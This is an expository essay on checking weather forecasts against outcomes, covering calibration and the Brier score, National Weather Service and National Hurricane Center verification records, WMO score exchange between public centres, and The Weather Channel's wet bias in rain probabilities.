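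When all the points lie on the same side of the diagonal, the forecasts are biased. Wilks's *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* reports strong biases towards cool and dry conditions in US seasonal outlooks. Those years were warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 period that the forecasters used as their norm. Warm seasons therefore occurred more often than the outlooks implied, which puts the points for "warm" above the diagonal.

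The reliability term comes from the vertical distances between the points and the diagonal, and resolution comes from their vertical distances to a horizontal line drawn at the base rate. The forecasts in a bin improve on always forecasting the base rate only if the bin's point is closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line. In the example, the 10% point is equally far from both, so over the 70 of 100 days with a 10% forecast, the forecaster did no better than someone who always said 30%.

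Without the counts, a reliability diagram can make a timid forecaster look good. Someone who says 30% on 98 days and 90% on the other two may have both points near the diagonal but has given almost no information. Brier asked for the counts in 1950 for this reason, and he thought forecasts near 0% or 100% were generally the most useful.

The number of days in each bin also affects how much to trust its point. If the true chance in a bin is *f*, the observed frequency in *n* independent cases has a standard error of √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*). The 80% point in the example comes from 20 days, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points. The observed 60% is a little over two standard errors too low, which is decent evidence of overconfidence. The 40% point lies on the diagonal, but it comes from ten days and has a standard error of 15 points, so the match is little evidence of good calibration.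 With 2,000 days at 80%, the standard error would be below one point.

As with Finley's tornadoes, the true errors are probably larger, because a single storm can decide the outcome at a dozen neighbouring stations.

Sampling error also inflates the reliability term, because chance moves points away from the diagonal. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issued the same 100 forecasts would still get about 0.005 on average, a third of the 0.015 in the table. Using more bins increases this inflation, but using fewer can hide errors, since a bin that covers 20% to 40% can look well calibrated when the forecasts are too low at one end and too high at the other. The same trade-off arises for hurricane formation probabilities and for the confidence levels stated in language models' answers.

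### The national verification programme

The Weather Bureau first tried the Brier score in-house, on six-hour rain forecasts by members of its Short Range Forecast Development Section. Brier published how often it rained for 85 of the forecasts, sorted into five bins by the stated chance of rain. Rain was more frequent where the stated chance was higher, but when forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Brier also reported some early criticism of the score, most of which he thought came from misunderstanding or from forecasters' disillusionment at how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

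Verification on a national scale began in April 1966. According to the National Weather Service, each main forecast office filled in a form every day for itself and for a group of stations in its area. The form recorded the office's forecast, the guidance it had received from the National Meteorological Center in Washington, and the weather that followed. Forecasters estimated the probability of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation in each of three 12-hour periods. They could choose from thirteen values: 0, 2, 5 and 10%, then steps of ten up to 100%.

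The entries in the programme's archive were supposed to match the public forecast, but they didn't always, because forecasters had some latitude over what to write for each station. That latitude ended in July 1975, when computers began to take the forecasts directly from the bulletins. The Weather Service also lost all the data for April 1970 and, because of a change of computers, many local forecasts from January 1982 to October 1983, mostly in the eastern states.

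The results soon became available outside the agency. The Weather Bureau wrote a report on recent trends in November 1967 and another on the performance of selected offices that December, and the National Weather Service later listed both for sale through a government clearinghouse. They were technical memoranda, so a member of the public would have had to know about them and order a copy. By 1986 researchers could also buy the forecasts and observations, on about six magnetic tapes at $160 each. The agency put later reports on its public website, such as Dagostaro and Dallavalle's *AFOS-Era Verification of Guidance and Local Aviation/Public Weather Forecasts* (1997), along with the rules in its *Verification Procedures*.

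Publishing the scores let people argue about whether forecasts had improved. In 1982 C. S. Ramage used the scores in an article titled "Have precipitation forecasts improved?" Glahn, who worked for the Weather Service, replied three years later with "Yes, precipitation forecasts have improved".

### Twenty years of scores

The 1986 summary by the National Weather Service supports Glahn. Its measure for rain is the percentage improvement in the Brier score over a climatological baseline, which is the skill score multiplied by 100. The baseline is how often it rained at each station in each month over 15 years. These are the results for local forecasts from the midnight (GMT) cycle:

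| Hours ahead | Cool season 1966–67 | Cool season 1985–86 | Warm season 1966 | Warm season 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–24 | 34.4 | 46.9 | 23.4 | 31.7 |
| 24–36 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 12.0 | 23.6 |
| 36–48 | 14.0 | 30.6 | 6.5 | 19.0 |

Skill is lower in the warm season because showers and thunderstorms are harder to predict than winter storms. Across seasons and lead times, scores rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points a year, and all the trends were statistically significant. Cool-season forecasts for 24–36 hours ahead scored 38.2 in 1985–86, about the same as the 38.0 for 12–24 hours ahead in 1967–68, so forecasters had gained about half a day of lead time in 18 years.

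Temperature forecasts improved too. In the 1966–67 cool season, 13.9% of the local forecasts made 36–48 hours ahead were wrong by more than 10 °F, compared with 6.3% in 1985–86. Most of the trends for 48–60 hours ahead were not significant, perhaps because those forecasts started only in October 1975.

The scores did not rise every year, and the Weather Service published the setbacks. Its *National Weather Service public forecast verification summary, April 1978 to March 1982* (1983) described a "reversal" in 1981 after several good years. In the 1986 figures, cool-season skill at 12–24 hours fell from 44.9 to 40.3 in 1981–82. The number of forecasts scored also fell, from 11,065 to 8,071, as the computer change took effect, so some of the drop in skill may be due to which stations were missing.

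### Does feedback explain the good calibration?

Skill scores can improve without better calibration. Skill rises when the reliability term falls, but also when resolution increases, as one would expect when computer models of the atmosphere improve. The 1986 summary doesn't separate these two effects.

In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) used routine forecasts and experiments in the United States, and concluded that forecasters could state well-calibrated probabilities. A 1981 review of calibration research, excerpted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), also described weather forecasters as "quite well calibrated" and said they typically had several years' experience of stating probabilities. Brier's 85 forecasts were much less well calibrated, since events given a probability of 80% or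 more happened only about 50% of the time.

A popular explanation is that forecasters get fast, unambiguous feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) offers theoretical support for this. It shows that people who learn the outcome of every earlier event before making their next assessment should always expect to be well calibrated. Without such feedback, they should expect this only if they regard the events as independent. However, the result is about what people should expect given their own beliefs, so someone with a bad model of the weather can expect to be calibrated and be wrong.

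Experiments moderately support the explanation. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people assessed probabilities better after training, even when it lasted only three sessions. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, which fits the idea that forecasters become calibrated about rain by practising rain forecasts. But about a third of the participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training, so some forecasters may never have needed the feedback.

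Forecasters also got help from statistical guidance. In the mid-1960s, Glahn recalls, the Weather Bureau sent no centrally prepared statistical forecasts to its local offices, and guidance on rain came from forecasters at the National Meteorological Center. A statistical product replaced that guidance in January 1972, according to Dallavalle (2020) in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*. It derived probabilities from the past relationship between model output and observed rain, a method that tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. By 1977 forecasters had been receiving these estimates for five years, and a forecaster who merely copied them could have looked well calibrated without having learned anything from outcomes.

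Local forecasters added information of their own to the guidance, most of all at short range. In the cool season of 1985–86, their forecasts for 12–24 hours ahead had a skill of 46.9, against 41.7 for the guidance. At 36–48 hours, the figures were 30.6 and 27.7. The forecasters would have been unlikely to keep this lead if their adjustments had been badly calibrated.

Feedback probably explains much of the calibration, but forecasters more likely learned from comparing their forecasts with the weather each day than from the scores headquarters sent them. Stanski and colleagues report that forecasters were frustrated with summary scores because they can't tell from an overall figure in which weather situations the forecasts go wrong. Separating the effect of feedback from that of guidance would require forecasters who stated rain probabilities for years without finding out whether it had rained,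 and nobody could keep them from seeing the weather for themselves.

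## The National Hurricane Center's yearly report on its own errors

The National Hurricane Center in Miami, part of the National Weather Service, forecasts hurricanes and tropical storms in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. After every season it compares its forecasts with what the storms did and publishes the errors. Its annual reports going back to 1968 are on its website.

The headline figures from those reports give a misleading trend when lined up, because each report follows the rules of its own time. Until 2001, the annual figures left out tropical depressions, the weakest class of tropical cyclone. The centre has also revised its assessment of some storms, including Hurricane Andrew of 1992, which it later upgraded from category 4 to category 5. For long comparisons, it recalculates the errors with current rules and data.

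The National Hurricane Center set up its verification web pages in March 2005 because people often asked how accurate its forecasts and computer models were (National Hurricane Center, 2005). Visitors can now download files that list the error of each forecast. The Atlantic track errors run from 1970 to 2025, and the intensity (wind speed) errors start in 1990.

The individual errors are useful because a few very large ones can raise an average. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) notes that the mean track error for 2021–25 was higher than the median at every lead time because a few forecasts, such as those for Philippe in 2023, had very large errors. A reader can use the files to recalculate the averages without Philippe.

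### The scoring rules

While a cyclone is active, the centre issues a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). The intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual wind speeds in knots, ignoring the sign, so that a forecast 10 knots too high doesn't cancel one 10 knots too low.

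The "actual" values come from the *best track*, a history of each storm that the centre's forecasters write after it is over. *How 'Good' are the Best Tracks?* (Landsea and Franklin, 2013) describes the procedure. One forecaster, chosen by rotation, examines all the data, including measurements that arrived too late for the original forecasts, and drafts a position and wind speed for every six hours. The other forecasters and the centre's managers then review the draft. Forecasters deliberately smooth the best track, leaving out most wobbles that last less than a day, so the recorded position can be five or ten miles from where a clear eye was.

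The centre scores a forecast only if the system was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the centre made the forecast and at the time the forecast was for. In 2025 the centre issued 240 Atlantic forecasts. It could score 215 of them at 12 hours, 148 at 48 hours and 64 at 120 hours, because many storms had died out or turned into another kind of weather system by the later times.

Sometimes a storm changes so unexpectedly that the National Hurricane Center issues a special advisory between the regular ones. According to the centre, the new forecast used to overwrite the old one in its records, so some of its worst forecasts were probably never scored. Since 2005 it has kept and scored the original.

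All the comparisons with computer models are *homogeneous*, meaning that the centre scores every system on the same cases. In 2025, official 48-hour track forecasts had a mean error of 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 cases. The comparison with the models covers only 135 of these, partly because Google DeepMind's hurricane model was unavailable for the first two storms, and the official error on those 135 was 49.2 nautical miles. The 13 excluded forecasts must have had a mean error of about 97 nautical miles. A model that was unavailable for those 13 would have had an unfair advantage if its error had been compared with the official 53.4.

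### CLIPER5 and the 2025 season

Storms that stall or turn back are harder to forecast than storms that move steadily, so the centre compares its track errors with those of a simple model, CLIPER5 (short for "climatology and persistence", with the 5 standing for five days). *The National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Model Guidance Suite* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2022) lists the model's inputs as the storm's position and wind speed, how both have been changing, and the date. CLIPER5 turns these into a forecast using statistics from past storms, which for the Atlantic are those of 1931–2004. It uses no other information about the current state of the atmosphere.

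Forecasters used the original CLIPER model of 1972 for real forecasts until better models replaced it, largely by the 1980s. Its five-day successor, CLIPER5, is now the baseline for measuring skill, and a track forecast with the same error as CLIPER5 has zero skill. The equivalent baseline for intensity, Decay-SHIFOR5, lowers a storm's predicted intensity wherever CLIPER5's track crosses land.

The centre can run these baselines on the estimates forecasters had at the time or on the best track. The best-track version has substantially smaller errors because it benefits from hindsight, so using it would make the forecasters look worse by comparison. The annual reports use the forecasters' estimates, which is fairer. Long historical comparisons have to use the best track because the original estimates are unavailable for older storms.

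For Atlantic track forecasts 48 hours ahead, CLIPER5's mean error in 2025 was 190.6 nautical miles, so the centre's skill was

(190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6 = 0.72, or 72%.

These are the 48-hour results for 2025 and for the five seasons before it:

| | 2020–24 average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official track error (nautical miles) | 58.7 | 53.4 |
| CLIPER5 track error (nautical miles) | 203.1 | 190.6 |
| Track skill | 71.1% | 72.0% |
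| Official intensity error (knots) | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Decay-SHIFOR5 intensity error (knots) | 16.5 | 23.1 |
| Intensity skill | 39.4% | 40.7% |

The track error was 9% smaller than in the previous five years, but the storms were also easier to forecast, as shown by a 6% fall in CLIPER5's error. If the centre had kept its earlier skill, its error would have been about 55.1 nautical miles. Easier storms therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

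The intensity error rose by 37%, but the baseline's error rose by 40%, so the centre's skill improved slightly. With unchanged skill, its error would have been 14.0 knots, slightly more than it was. The improvement was larger at 120 hours, where the centre's error rose by half, from 13.6 to 20.4 knots, while the baseline's error rose by 90%. Skill at that range increased from 31.7% to 46.0%.

The season was hard to forecast because three of its five hurricanes reached category 5 and several storms strengthened very fast. A storm undergoes *rapid intensification* when its maximum wind increases by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. This happened 23 times in 2025 and affected about 10% of the forecasts.

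A rise of 1.3 percentage points in one season is no evidence that the forecasters have improved, because the 148 cases come from just over a dozen storms and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors.

### The two missed targets

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires US federal agencies to set measurable goals and report whether they met them. Under the act, the National Hurricane Center reports the year's mean track error and mean intensity error for Atlantic forecasts made 48 hours ahead, a lead time that often matters to emergency managers.

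The targets have become much stricter. Brennan (2012), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification*, a talk at a hurricane conference, gave the targets and results for 2011, which can be set beside those for 2025:

| | Target | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track, 2011 (nautical miles) | 87 | 70.8 | Met |
| Track, 2025 (nautical miles) | 52 | 53.4 | Missed |
| Intensity, 2011 (knots) | 13 | 14.4 | Missed |
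| Intensity, 2025 (knots) | 10 | 13.7 | Missed |

The centre missed its track target in 2025, although its error was 17 nautical miles smaller than the error that met the target in 2011. The miss was also much smaller than the normal variation between seasons. The centre warns that in some years the mean error has differed from the long-term trend by as much as 50 nautical miles.

Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the missed intensity target mainly to the high share of rapid intensification. The baseline supports this explanation, since forecasters would have needed a skill of 57% to get the error down to 10 knots in 2025, far above the 39% of the previous five years. A skill target would have allowed for the difficult season, but it would have been harder to explain to Congress and would have depended on the choice of baseline.

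The report's main text states plainly that both targets were missed. Its abstract mentions neither target, though it says that intensity errors were above the five-year average. Brennan was blunter in 2012, when one of the slides for emergency managers read "No progress with intensity". Intensity errors have since fallen modestly, with large swings from year to year.

The 2025 report also gives the direction of the errors. On average, five-day track forecasts put the storm 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast. The mean error at that range was 162 nautical miles, so most of the larger errors must have been in roughly the same direction. Five-day wind forecasts were 8.8 knots too low on average.

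### Testing storm-formation probabilities before release

The centre also forecasts whether an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. For years its outlooks described the chance only in words. Before it published the chances in categories, it checked whether its forecasters could estimate them.

*Verification of the National Hurricane Center's Experimental Probabilistic Tropical Cyclone Genesis Forecasts* (Brown, Franklin and Rhome) describes the first tests. Researchers sorted the wording of past outlooks, from 2005 and 2006, into low, medium and high chances of a cyclone forming. In the Atlantic, cyclones formed in 2.7%, 20.4% and 53.1% of cases respectively, which suggested that three categories could work. In 2007 forecasters began giving each disturbance a probability of becoming a cyclone within 48 hours, in steps of 10%. The centre kept these figures in-house and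 scored them after the season.

In the Atlantic, a cyclone formed after 24% of the forecasts that gave a 30% chance, which is decent calibration. A cyclone formed after only 15% of the forecasts that gave a 50% chance, but there were few of these. In the eastern Pacific, forecasters were far too cautious. A cyclone formed after 91% of the forecasts that gave a chance of 40% or more.

The public therefore got only the three categories in 2008, while the forecasters went on recording probabilities in-house. The National Hurricane Center's *Graphical Tropical Weather Outlook* gives the combined Atlantic results for 2007 and 2008, which the centre used to redraw the categories for 2009:

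| Category | Average stated chance | Observed frequency | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 6% | 916 |
| Medium | 37% | 34% | 243 |
| High | 70% | 62% | 109 |

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score shows how good these forecasts were. The calculation treats every forecast in a category as if it had given the category's average. A cyclone formed in about 16.2% of the 1,268 cases, and the three terms are:

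- reliability term = (916 × 0.02² + 243 × 0.03² + 109 × 0.08²) / 1,268 = 0.001
- resolution = (916 × 0.102² + 243 × 0.178² + 109 × 0.458²) / 1,268 = 0.032
- uncertainty = 0.162 × 0.838 = 0.136

The Brier score is 0.001 − 0.032 + 0.136 = 0.105. Forecasting 16.2% every time would have scored 0.136, so the skill is about 0.23.

Better calibration would have added less than 0.01 to that skill. The main weakness of the forecasts was low resolution, and more than half of the resolution they had came from the 109 forecasts in the high category.

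In the eastern Pacific table, forecasters stated chances of 11%, 38% and 69%, and the observed frequencies were 19%, 52% and 79%. The same calculation gives a skill of about 0.14. Perfect calibration would have raised it to 0.18, so the forecasters lost about a quarter of their possible skill to poor calibration.

These figures are rough. The three groups are so wide that they hide detail, including the bad results at 50% in 2007. The forecasters issued a new probability for the same disturbance every six hours, so the 109 high forecasts involve far fewer than 109 separate disturbances. They also gave probabilities only to disturbances they mentioned, so the table would not include a cyclone that grew out of one they had overlooked.

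Forecasters now estimate the chance that a cyclone will form within seven days as well as within 48 hours. In 2025 they made 664 such forecasts in the Atlantic and 721 in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues call the 48-hour forecasts generally well calibrated in both oceans, though slightly too low in the Atlantic between 70% and 90%. The seven-day forecasts were less well calibrated. In the Atlantic, cyclones formed more often than forecast when the stated chance was 10–30%, and in the eastern Pacific they did so over most of the range from 10% to 80%. The caution that Brown and colleagues found in the eastern Pacific in 2007 seems to persist in the longer forecasts.

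The centre has also tested longer track forecasts in-house. Its forecasters began making four- and five-day forecasts in 2001, two years before releasing them to the public, and in 2018 they began making six- and seven-day forecasts without releasing them. The longer forecasts needed a new baseline. DeMaria and colleagues found that too few storms last seven days to extend CLIPER5 in the usual way, so the centre developed another climatology-and-persistence model, which calculates the storm's path step by step.

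### A forecast cone built from past errors

The centre also uses its past track errors to draw the *forecast cone* that television viewers see on hurricane maps. The cone encloses circles along the predicted path, one for each lead time. The centre sets the radius of each circle so that two-thirds of its track errors from the previous five years would fall inside.

For 48-hour Atlantic forecasts, the circle's radius is 62 nautical miles in 2026, down from 67 in 2025 and 95 in 2012. The five-day radius is 200 nautical miles, down from 236 in 2012. Because the radii are based on forecast errors from past seasons, they are the same for every Atlantic storm in a given year, even if forecasters are much less sure about one storm than another.

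If future errors resemble past ones, the storm's centre will be outside any one circle about a third of the time. The cone also shows only where the centre may go, and wind and flooding extend much further. Brennan warned that as the cone gets smaller, damage outside it becomes more likely. Better forecasts could therefore mislead people who assume they are safe outside the cone.

The centre also uses its past errors to calculate the chances of strong winds and storm surge at particular places. It separates errors in timing from errors in direction in these calculations, because the timing errors tend to be larger in forecasts made 48 hours or more ahead.

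### Forecasters who write their own truth record

One objection is that the same forecasters write both the forecasts and the best track. Even honest forecasters don't know exactly what a storm did. Aircraft observations are available for only about 30% of the times in the Atlantic best tracks, and the rest depend largely on satellites.

In 2010, Landsea and Franklin asked eleven people at the centre to estimate the average error in the best tracks they had written. For wind speed, the answers averaged about 12 knots for tropical storms observed mainly by satellite and 8 knots for those also observed by aircraft. For major hurricanes, the averages were 14 and 11 knots. The estimated error in a tropical storm's position was about 35 nautical miles with satellites alone and 22 with aircraft. Landsea and Franklin call these subjective guesses "ball-park" estimates. Two outside researchers, Torn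 and Snyder, instead used the differences between satellite and aircraft measurements in *Uncertainty of Tropical Cyclone Best-Track Information* (2013), and estimated an error of about 7 knots for maximum wind.

Even 7 knots is more than the centre's 12-hour intensity error, which was 5.9 knots in 2025. Forecasts can't really be closer to the truth than the best track they are checked against, unless the two share the same errors, which they probably do. If satellites make a storm look 10 knots too strong, the forecaster starts from that value, and whoever compiles the best track may later record it too, in which case the mistake never shows up as a forecast error. The shortest-range intensity scores therefore probably make the centre's forecasts look more accurate than they are. The problem is smaller for track forecasts two or more days ahead, because their errors are well above the uncertainty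 in the storm's recorded position.

Uncertainty in the best track also limits how much improvement anyone can measure. A federal research programme had set a goal of halving intensity errors. Landsea (2013) warned in *How Good are the "Best Tracks"?* that errors of about 10 knots in the record might make this goal unachievable without much better observations. The target for intensity error in 2025 was also 10 knots.

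Deliberate cheating seems unlikely. Several colleagues review each best track, although all of them work at the centre. Engineers, insurers and climate researchers also use the record, so distorting it to improve the scores would damage their work. The centre also reported missing its 2025 track target, which is some evidence against cheating. Shifting the recorded positions an average of 1.4 nautical miles towards the forecasts would have met the target, and the best track gives positions only to the nearest 6 nautical miles or so.

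### Is CLIPER5 too easy to beat?

Critics have argued that CLIPER5 and its intensity counterpart are poor measures of how difficult a season was. They recommended using a *consensus* instead, a combination of several computer models' forecasts, particularly for judging the forecasters. On the 135 cases in the 2025 model comparison, the centre's 48-hour track skill is 74% against CLIPER5. It is 18% against TVCA, one of the consensus forecasts available to the forecasters, and 6% against HCCA, a consensus that corrects for the models' past biases.

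In reply, the centre cites an unpublished study of the 1990 to 2009 seasons. The errors of CLIPER5, the track baseline, explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. The intensity baseline's errors explained 50% to 69% of the variance in official intensity errors at all lead times. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that the baselines are suitable, "if imperfect", for a whole season or longer, but less useful for a single storm.

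This defence is good for intensity and short-range track forecasts but weak at five days. The centre began making five-day forecasts only in 2001, so the 23% comes from at most nine seasons, and a relationship that loose among nine points could easily be due to chance.

Skill against a consensus of models indicates what human forecasters add to the models they consult. It is less useful for tracking progress, because the consensus changes as the models improve and the centre reviews which ones to include. A forecaster who got better every year could show no gain if the consensus improved just as fast. CLIPER5 is a much better baseline for measuring progress over decades because it rarely changes and anyone can run it on old storms. The centre could publish skill against both baselines, since its error tables already contain everything needed to calculate them.

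### Storms and warnings left out of the scores

In *NOAA Should Assess Opportunities to Improve Hurricane Forecasts and Warnings*, an audit from January 2025, the US Commerce Department's inspector general criticised the rule about which forecasts count. The official scores leave out storms that are still forming or already dissipating, although these can also kill people. (NOAA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, is the weather service's parent agency.) The centre also published no scores for its watches and warnings.

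The auditors' main example was Tropical Storm Imelda, which formed off the Texas coast in September 2019. The centre had not forecast its development, and the only tropical storm warning came 18 minutes before the first report of tropical storm conditions on the coast, when warnings are supposed to come 36 hours ahead. Imelda caused five deaths and $5 billion in damage. Yet the centre's three official forecasts for the storm were more accurate than its five-year average, so they counted as a success by the official measure.

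NOAA answered that all the deaths and most of the damage came from flooding, and that local weather offices had issued flood watches and warnings before the storm came ashore. The death toll is therefore a poor measure of the centre's mistake, but the mistake still didn't affect the official scores at all. The centre's reason for the rule is that a system without a well-defined circulation is hard to locate precisely, which is a fair reason not to calculate a track error for it. But that doesn't explain why the centre couldn't count how often its warnings came too late, although officials told the auditors that such hazard forecasts are difficult to verify because there are too few storms and observations.

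The auditors also used the centre's published errors to criticise the lead time of its warnings. The centre had not lengthened it since 2010, although its 72-hour forecasts had become as accurate as its 48-hour forecasts were that year. Officials replied that it was unclear whether users wanted earlier warnings, which would be less certain. Emergency managers in two southeastern states told the auditors that the standard watches and warnings generally came too late for evacuation decisions.

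NOAA accepted all the recommendations, including one to find a way to measure the performance that the scores leave out. The report on the 2025 season, published more than a year later, still used the old rule. It did find that forecasts made while US coastal watches or warnings were in effect had smaller track errors at every lead time than those made at other times, probably because aircraft had collected more data on storms near land. It gave no figures for how early the warnings came or how many proved unnecessary.

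## How rival forecasters are compared with one another

When the National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts, it also decides which storms count. If two rival forecasters each chose which storms to count, both could honestly claim to be the more accurate. Public weather centres avoid this problem by agreeing on common rules and exchanging their scores. Commercial forecasters have no such agreement, so much of the evidence about them comes from academics and from ForecastWatch, a company that some of them pay.

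### The exchange between public centres

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, coordinates the exchange. Its *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System* (WMO, 2023) sets out the rules, separating standard practices, which centres must follow, from recommendations. One standard practice is that verification results "shall be available" to accompany the forecast products. But the system exists to supply WMO's members and other operational organisations, so it is unclear whether the rule also covers the general public.

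WMO has assigned *lead centres* to compare the scores. In 2011 its congress approved the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, as lead centre for models that produce a single forecast. According to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*, the role is to ensure that centres routinely exchange their scores and to present the comparisons consistently.

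The Japan Meteorological Agency does the same for *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 15 of an ensemble's 25 runs produce heavy rain, the stated chance of heavy rain is 60%. Both lead centres run their own forecasting models, so each competes in the comparison it compiles.

The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024) lists 13 centres, including those of Brazil, China, India, Russia and the United States. They submit monthly scores under these rules:

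| | Rule for ensembles |
|---|---|
| Variables | Pressure, temperature, wind and precipitation, at set levels of the atmosphere |
| Events | For example, more than 1, 5, 10 or 25 mm of precipitation in 24 hours |
| Regions | The tropics (20°S to 20°N) and the rest of each hemisphere |
| Grid points | Weighted by the cosine of latitude, because points crowd together near the poles |
| Climatology | One shared set of long-term averages, supplied by ECMWF |
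| Scores | Error of the ensemble's average, spread of the runs, reliability tables and the continuous ranked probability score |

The continuous ranked probability score is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, so it can score forecasts of a quantity, such as temperature, as well as yes/no events. For a single forecast it equals the mean absolute error, which allows comparison of an ensemble with a single run of the same model. The guideline gives sample figures from January 2009 for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa. Nine days ahead, the Japanese ensemble scored 44.6 metres in the northern hemisphere and the single run scored 63.2 (lower is better).

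A reliability table gives the counts behind a reliability diagram. In the sample for October 2003, the event is a sea-level pressure more than 1.5 standard deviations above normal, one day ahead. These are four of its 26 rows, converted to percentages:

| Runs that forecast the event | Stated chance | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 25 | 20% | 6% |
| 13 of 25 | 52% | 30% |
| 20 of 25 | 80% | 65% |
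| 25 of 25 | 100% | 97% |

The ensemble predicted unusually high pressure too often that month, although a few large weather systems could account for much of the error. Anyone with the table can work this out without relying on the Japanese agency's assessment of its own model.

Centres must score the raw ensemble, before any statistical correction. This makes the comparison of models fair, but the scores don't describe the forecasts people see, which weather services have often corrected.

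The rules also don't fully standardise what counts as the truth. Centres score many forecasts against an *analysis*, a model's best reconstruction of the atmosphere from the available observations. WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification (CG-FV) Final Report* (2012) acknowledged that this part of the verification was not standardised, because each centre used its own analysis. If a model runs too cold, its analysis may be too cold as well, and the scores then miss part of the error. The hurricane forecasters' best track has the same weakness. For ensemble forecasts of precipitation, the current guideline recommends checking against a shared list of weather stations, but centres may use an analysis instead.

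A binding rule doesn't guarantee quick compliance. The 2011 congress also approved new scoring procedures. When WMO reviewed the progress of 14 centres a year later, only ECMWF was using them and routinely producing scores in the new format, and three centres had reported nothing.

### Who can see the scores

In 2012, the members of WMO's verification group had logins for ECMWF's comparison site. The group recommended letting all WMO members log in with their WMO accounts, but the public would still have had no access.

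Access is wider now, at least to the scoring rules. ECMWF explains them on a public wiki that links to plots of the results, but doesn't say there whether the plots need a login. The Japan Meteorological Agency restricts its upload site to registered centres and publishes the centres' tables on a separate website, normally within a day. It mentions no login for that website, but says it is for WMO members. The public can also read ECMWF's evaluations of its own forecasts, which include comparisons with other global centres where figures are available.

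For seasonal forecasts, the 2007 text of WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* requires a reliability diagram for each region that also shows the number of forecasts at each probability. The events are temperature or rainfall in the upper, middle or lower third of the historical range. The baseline for single-valued forecasts is climatology. Centres must also report error bars, because there are far fewer seasonal forecasts to check than daily ones.

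The same standard calls for a table of hits and false alarms at every point of a grid with 2.5° spacing. A weather service in Kenya could add up the tables for the points that cover Kenya to work out how good a foreign centre's forecasts are there. Köppen similarly wanted forecasters to publish the whole table in the debate over Finley's tornado forecasts. The scores that WMO recommends for these tables include Peirce's measure of 1884, under another name, the Hanssen–Kuipers score.

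### The Weather Channel's wet bias

Commercial forecasters don't take part in this exchange, so outsiders have had to collect their forecasts. For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), Bickel and Kim collected rain probabilities from the website of the American television network, which did not archive its forecasts. They copied the probabilities once a day with an Excel macro from November 2004 to January 2006, for the same day and up to nine days ahead.

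The researchers began with one city in each state and checked the forecasts against hourly readings from the nearest weather station, counting 0.01 inch or more as rain. They dropped eight cities whose nearest station was more than 20 km away, which left 42 cities and 169,163 forecasts.

The website's same-day forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but it rained only 5.5% of the time when they gave a 20% chance of rain. Overall, they gave an average chance of 23.2% and it rained in 18.0% of cases, a difference of 5.2 percentage points. This tendency to overstate the chance of rain is called the *wet bias*. From April to September, it averaged 8.6 points.

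Most of the bias came from forecasts of a 20% chance of rain, which made up 4,930 of the website's 17,338 same-day forecasts. They implied about 715 more wet periods than occurred, roughly four-fifths of the total excess of 900. The same-day forecasts had a skill of 36% against the average frequency of rain. Reading "20%" as "5.5%", which is how often rain followed those forecasts, could have raised the skill to about 40%.

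The long-range forecasts had a different fault. Eight days ahead, the website gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Forecasts for eight and nine days ahead had negative skill, so users would have done better to take the average frequency of rain as each day's forecast.

### Why the forecasts were too wet

The statistician Nate Silver gives a popular explanation in a passage quoted in Curry's *The weatherman is not a moron* (2012). People don't mind a wrong forecast of rain, he wrote, but they curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins their picnic. The Weather Channel doesn't seem to have replied officially, but in the same passage Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, says that with unbiased rain forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble".

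Bickel and Kim, whom Rose had helped to understand the company's methods, suggested a more technical cause. The Weather Channel's forecasters edited the description of the weather rather than the probabilities. When they changed "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example, a program adjusted the probabilities to fit. The program counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast and seems to have treated all probabilities in that range as nearly the same, which would explain why the errors were concentrated at the low end.

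Both explanations could be true. A company that expects complaints about unexpected rain has little reason to fix a tool that overstates the chance of rain. Rose's remark is good evidence that the company was willing to accept the bias, but weaker evidence that anyone introduced it on purpose.

There is better evidence of intent for the missing 50% forecasts. According to *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), The Weather Channel deliberately avoided that number because it believed users would take it as an admission of ignorance. But rain fell only about 22% of the time, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. Murphy would have called this inconsistency, because the forecaster sometimes judged the chance of rain to be 50% but never told the public.

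### The Weather Channel against the National Weather Service

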